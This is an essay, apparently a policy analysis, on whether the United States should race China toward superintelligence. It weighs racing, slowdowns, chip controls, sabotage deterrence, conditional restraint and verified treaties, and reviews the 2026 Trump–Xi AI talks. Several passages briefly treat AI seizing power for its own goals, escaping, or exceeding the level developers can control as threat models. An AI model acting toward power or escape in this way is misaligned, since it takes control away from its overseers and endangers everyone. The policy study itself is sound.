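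They think haste adds more danger than it seems to, because it weakens safety research. In a model they borrow from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, a developer is safe as long as its AI stays below the level of capability the developer knows how to control. Tests can warn a developer that it is about to exceed that level, but the warning is useless if the developer would lose too much by stopping. Speed also leaves researchers less time to learn from each generation of AI. If a race doubles the pace of development, each generation lasts half as long before its successor replaces it.

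Defenders of racing answer that faster progress helps safety research, because researchers need powerful systems to study and may eventually use them as assistants. They may well be right, and researchers could learn more per month from a newer model than from an older one. But a race would still leave them less time to study each model.

Technical research also addresses only one of the five dangers that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list, the danger that AI seizes power for its own goals. The others are misuse by whoever controls the AI, preventive war, a series of disruptions from which society can't recover, and a gradual transfer of power to machines as competitors increasingly rely on them. Laws and treaties would have to deal with much of this, and a race doesn't leave enough time to make them.

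A hostile rival increases the danger of war. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to speed up the automation of warfare. A weaker state that was losing ground might even let machines decide when to launch nuclear weapons, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for this. Nobody can count AI the way they count missiles, so each side might overestimate its own strength. One side might also enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already hacked its computers.

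Rendall and colleagues are less sure that either country would attack the other's data centres. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, a cyberattack might fail, and it is hard to imagine anyone bombing a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and clear signs of an intelligence explosion could make leaders willing to do so again. As thezvi points out in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, a country about to face superintelligence knows that waiting could leave it too late to act, even though it doesn't know what is coming.

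### Does a lead buy time for safety?

Aschenbrenner argues that the danger of losing control of AI is a reason to race. In Situational Awareness, he expects that the United States may have to delay for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, or devote much of its computing power to alignment. A two-year lead would let it give up some of that lead to do so, but if the lead were only two months, fear of China would make it press ahead without doing either.

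In the worked example, a leader could gain by giving up some of its chance of winning for safety. This can hold even if China always hurries and only the United States can cut its risk of causing a catastrophe from 15 to 5 per cent. If the United States would win 80 per cent of the time by hurrying, being careful is still the better choice as long as its chance of winning stays above about 68 per cent. If the two countries are level, its chance can fall only from 50 to about 43 per cent before hurrying becomes the better choice. A leader can therefore give up more of its chance of winning for safety than a country in a close race can.

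This is a good argument for having a lead, but it supports racing only if racing lengthens the lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reported in 2025 that experts generally rate AI companies' security at level two or three on a five-level scale, where level five would keep out the most capable state hackers. Aschenbrenner himself warned that China could steal American algorithms, or the AI itself, and then overtake the United States by being less careful. Until the companies can keep their secrets, faster American progress also helps China, and better security may protect the lead more than faster development would.

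The government also has to be willing to use its lead to slow down. In September 2026 President Trump said that the United States was ahead "by at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and that some people said two years, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Two years is the lead Aschenbrenner hoped for, yet Trump added that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumed the government would care about safety. An official who defends racing as a way to gain time should be able to say how large a lead is enough and what the country would then do more slowly.

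### What would the winner do next?

The pseudonymous writer Gwern asks in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* what the United States would do if it built AGI a year or two before China. Its success would prove that AGI was possible and reveal much about how to build it, so an alarmed China would start a crash programme of its own. The United States could hack that programme, bomb it, buy China off by sharing the technology, or enjoy a year of rapid growth until China caught up. Gwern complains that advocates of racing don't say which they have in mind. Asking the AGI for a plan wouldn't help if the government would refuse to carry out any plan that would work. The mathematician John von Neumann had a plan of this kind, to bomb Moscow immediately and so keep the American nuclear monopoly.

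Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to squeeze decades of military progress into a few years, so a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's advantage in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition's weapons were 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, and it destroyed more than 3,000 tanks while losing 31. Under his plan, once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer China a deal. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of superintelligence in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise that nobody would interfere in its affairs.

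Rendall and colleagues doubt that China would wait passively for this offer. If China refused it, the United States would have to intimidate China or overthrow its government, and they think doing either without unacceptable losses could be very difficult. China would also have little reason to believe the promise, because a country strong enough to disarm it could break its word later. And if the lead turned out not to be decisive, the United States would have accepted the dangers of a race and would still have to negotiate with a China that was about to have AGI too.

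In a 2025 essay, "Racing Toward Clarity", the political scientist Sarah Kreps argued that faster development of AGI could make relations between states more stable. Rendall and colleagues cite her among those who think AGI could prevent some wars that begin in misjudgment, since it might be less prone than people to emotion and faulty reasoning. Faster development could also shorten the period in which neither side knows who is ahead. The argument is strongest if the rival is committed to racing, because American restraint would not then prevent the transition to AGI. But faster development also gives governments less time to understand each new capability, and China might fight to prevent a clear American victory.

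### Slowing down inside the lead

Amodei accepts that a lead gives companies time, and he wants them to start using it now. In September 2026 he called for companies to slow, but not stop, improving their models' capabilities so that safety work could keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan. Each leading company would give outside evaluators permanent access, like that of employees, to check whether it followed its own safety rules. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on speed. Governments would help because some of these agreements would be legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Meanwhile, tighter controls on chips and better protection against theft would keep China behind.

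According to Kumari, Amodei concedes that the size of the lead limits this plan. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the danger. But the estimates above put the American lead at only six to nine months, so a committed China that kept up its present speed would overtake the United States within the first year of a delay. Democracies could delay for a year without falling behind if China's progress depends partly on following American work. If China moved at half its usual speed without new American models to learn from, a year's delay would use up six months of the lead and leave the United States at most three months ahead. A two-year delay would require China's cooperation or a longer lead.

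Parts of the plan would use up hardly any of the lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety measures affect the race so little that it isn't clear whether they help or hurt America's chances. This is a good answer to objections to evaluators and tests, but it doesn't cover a deliberate delay of a year. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with Trump's view that whoever wins AI wins. A delay would help a rival committed to racing, but it might still be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of catastrophe enough.

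Karpf (2026), another critic, distrusts the person making the proposal. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Amodei's own company is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. He doubts that the industry should police itself. A limit on speed could protect whichever company was ahead when the limit began, which is a reason for someone other than the companies to set it. Bauschard asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. If China is motivated only by fear, it might find a slow American advance to superiority almost as alarming as a fast one.

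According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all supported the proposal, but Trump rejected a slowdown. Without the government, companies can still admit evaluators, as Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to do, but they would find it much harder to agree on a limit to how fast they develop AI.

### Withholding chips

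Export controls protect the American lead by slowing China, so they don't require American companies to move faster. They also don't depend on trusting China, because a Chinese company without enough chips can't train the largest models, whatever its government intends.

How much they slow China is uncertain. In 2024 Aschenbrenner estimated that a Chinese chip cost only two to three times as much as an Nvidia chip for the same performance, which he thought China could afford. He expected electricity to be a tighter limit than chips, and China had added about as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. In November 2026, by contrast, Bessent said China was "probably many years behind" in making its own chips, and had ordered few of the H200s it was allowed to buy because it was trying to make its own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military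 AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The low orders are also weak evidence that China is not rushing to build superintelligence. If it were, it would probably have bought every H200 it could get, unless it was more afraid of depending on American suppliers than of falling behind for a few years.

The controls cost American companies sales. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* questioned whether they were worth that loss, because it judged that AI progress had reached a plateau. That judgment has not held up well. By September 2026 Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer, and AI systems were helping to build their successors.

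### Threatening sabotage

"Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, proposes a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction. Each state would threaten to wreck any project aimed at superintelligence, by covert sabotage if possible, then by open cyberattacks, and with missiles as a last resort. If every state believed the threats, none would build superintelligence. The scheme does not depend on China's goodwill. A state committed to racing might ignore the threats, but it would still lose time if someone disabled its data centre.

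Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the idea deserves study but doubt that it could last. Sabotage does not stop algorithms and chips from improving, and these improvements would eventually let small, scattered data centres do the work of one large one. Projects would also become harder to hack as AI helped to defend them. States could then threaten only missile strikes, and one of them might strike a data centre in the mistaken belief that its rival was training a dangerous system there. The scheme also deters only if both sides understand it, and a government that does not believe superintelligence is possible will not expect an attack for trying to build it.

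A race brings its own risk of nuclear war, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can't say which risk is greater. Much depends on how long deterrence has to hold. If deterrence carried a 2 per cent risk of war each year, the risk over ten years would be 18 per cent. That is higher than the 15 per cent risk of catastrophe from racing in the worked example, although many wars would be far less terrible than extinction. A threat of sabotage might therefore be useful for gaining a year or two, but much less useful as a permanent arrangement.

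### Holding back on conditions

The United States could also offer to hold back for as long as China does, and race only if it sees China racing. Against a committed racer, this amounts to starting late. If the late start lowers the American chance of winning from 50 to 40 per cent, the offer is worth 49.3 points, about 6 fewer than racing immediately. Against a conditional racer, the offer is worth 90 points, compared with 55.25 for racing immediately.

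Racing immediately is then the better choice only if the probability that China is a committed racer is above 85 per cent. That threshold would fall to 66 per cent if a late start cut the chance of winning to 20 per cent. In the original example, where the alternative was to hold back permanently, the threshold was 55 per cent. Officials who were quite sure that China was hostile could therefore still have good reason to make the offer first, provided they could see whether China complied.

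An agreement with inspections would help rivals see what each other is doing, but Aschenbrenner calls a safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that governments that took superintelligence seriously enough to sign one would also know that a few months' lead might be permanent, and would be too tempted to cheat. He contrasts this with nuclear arms control in the 1980s, which left each side with thousands of warheads, so a country that secretly built more would have gained little.

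Whether he is right depends on how quickly inspectors could catch a cheat. Suppose a secret project needs nine months to reach a decisive advantage. If inspectors have a 10 per cent chance of finding it each month, the project has a 39 per cent chance of going undetected that long. If their monthly chance is 30 per cent, the project's chance falls to 4 per cent. But if the project needs only three months, even these better inspectors will miss it 34 per cent of the time. An agreement is therefore safer if it stops both countries well short of an intelligence explosion. It also becomes less safe over time, because better algorithms let a cheat do more with fewer chips.

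Catching a cheat is useful only if someone can then stop the project or impose a penalty that outweighs the gain from cheating. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point, but admit that few people have made concrete proposals. Sanctions that might deter a country seeking a commercial advantage would hardly deter one that expected to rule the world within months. An agreement with a hostile China would therefore also need a way to shut the project down, or an American programme ready to restart at once.

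### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The talks so far are much more modest than any such agreement. When Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November. The White House gave no date for opening the channel, and the two governments left open which incidents it would cover and what they would tell each other, as the Greek technology site InfoCom noted. Trump told reporters he didn't want to share much, because "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "under human control", according to Business Today's *Trump Xi meet*.

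The White House calls this the superintelligence dialogue, which makes it sound more ambitious than it is. Trump dislikes the word "artificial", and his administration now uses "super intelligence", or SI, for AI in general.

Bessent said on 10 November that, besides the exchanges on testing, the two sides would discuss how to keep humans in control. He warned that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). In his prepared remarks, he did not say whether the incident channel was working yet, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

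Six days later, the American government restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in other countries. Bessent's department, the Treasury, helped write the rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. He said the agreement had nothing to do with the competition, in which "We must stay ahead." Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and said both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". But *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that he ruled out any that would destroy trillions of dollars of value, and repeated that "whoever wins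 SI wins".

Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), citing the state news agency Xinhua, reports Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to guard against the risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports this alongside Bessent's account. The two are compatible, but Xi's reported words concern AI as a whole, while Bessent described a specific military pledge. Neither government can easily accuse the other of breaking the pledge until both publish the same text.

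Even a firm pledge about military decisions would not limit how fast either country builds AI. It could make an accidental war less likely, but a human who must approve an attack might still have only seconds to think. It is also weak evidence of a government's intentions, since a hostile government could make the same promise while giving up almost nothing. The incident channel could be more useful, because even enemies need a quick way to tell each other that an AI system has escaped and that an attack was not deliberate.

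### What works whether China is hostile or afraid?

American officials don't know whether China is committed to racing, so they need to consider how each option would turn out if they were wrong about China's intentions.

| Option | Main cost | If China is hostile | If China is only afraid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing flat out | More risk of war and loss of control | May prevent a Chinese victory | Provokes a race nobody wanted |
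| Slowing down within the lead | Part of the lead | Works until the lead runs out | Reassures China a little |
| Chip controls | Lost sales | Slow China without its consent | Make it more afraid |
| Threats of sabotage | Risk of war | Gain time while sabotage is possible | Make it more afraid, unless both sides accept them |
| Conditional restraint | A later start if China races | Lowers the chance of winning | Can prevent the race |
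| Verified agreement | Intrusive inspections | Works if inspectors are faster than cheats | Can prevent the race |
| Better security at AI companies | Money and some speed | Protects the lead | Does little harm if the United States is not racing |

Conditional restraint limits the damage if a government misjudges whether China is hostile or only afraid. Racing at full speed does badly if China is only afraid, as does unconditional restraint, which is not in the table, if China is hostile. Conditional restraint depends on being able to resume racing quickly, so a government offering it would continue to guard its laboratories and maintain its data centres. Ordinary safety research could also continue.

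Chip controls could work better, whether China is hostile or frightened, if the United States offered to relax them in exchange for inspections. A hostile China would probably refuse and stay short of chips, while a frightened one could accept and get both chips and evidence that the United States was not racing in secret. The current rules slow China down but offer no such exchange, so China has no way to earn better treatment by holding back.

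The United States could also make itself and its allies harder to dominate, for example by using AI to repair the software that runs power stations and military communications. This would limit the harm from misjudging China and give a peaceful China little to fear. Rendall and colleagues say that several writers want to steer AI towards such defensive uses, but that nobody yet knows how well this would work against superintelligence. Some defences, such as a perfect missile shield, would frighten even a peaceful rival.

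Of these measures, sharing safety research requires the least sacrifice, and it doesn't depend on China's agreement. Rendall and colleagues argue that no state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to publish any solution it finds. The benefit would also extend beyond China, since a 2020 survey they cite counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, including some run by people who dismissed the dangers.

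A hostile China could use the same research to keep control of an AI and then use that AI for conquest. Sharing would still be right on the scores in the worked example, because Chinese domination is worth 30 points and extinction is worth 0. Someone who thought enslavement was worse than extinction would have a reason to keep the research secret, at least if they were confident that no American company needed it more.
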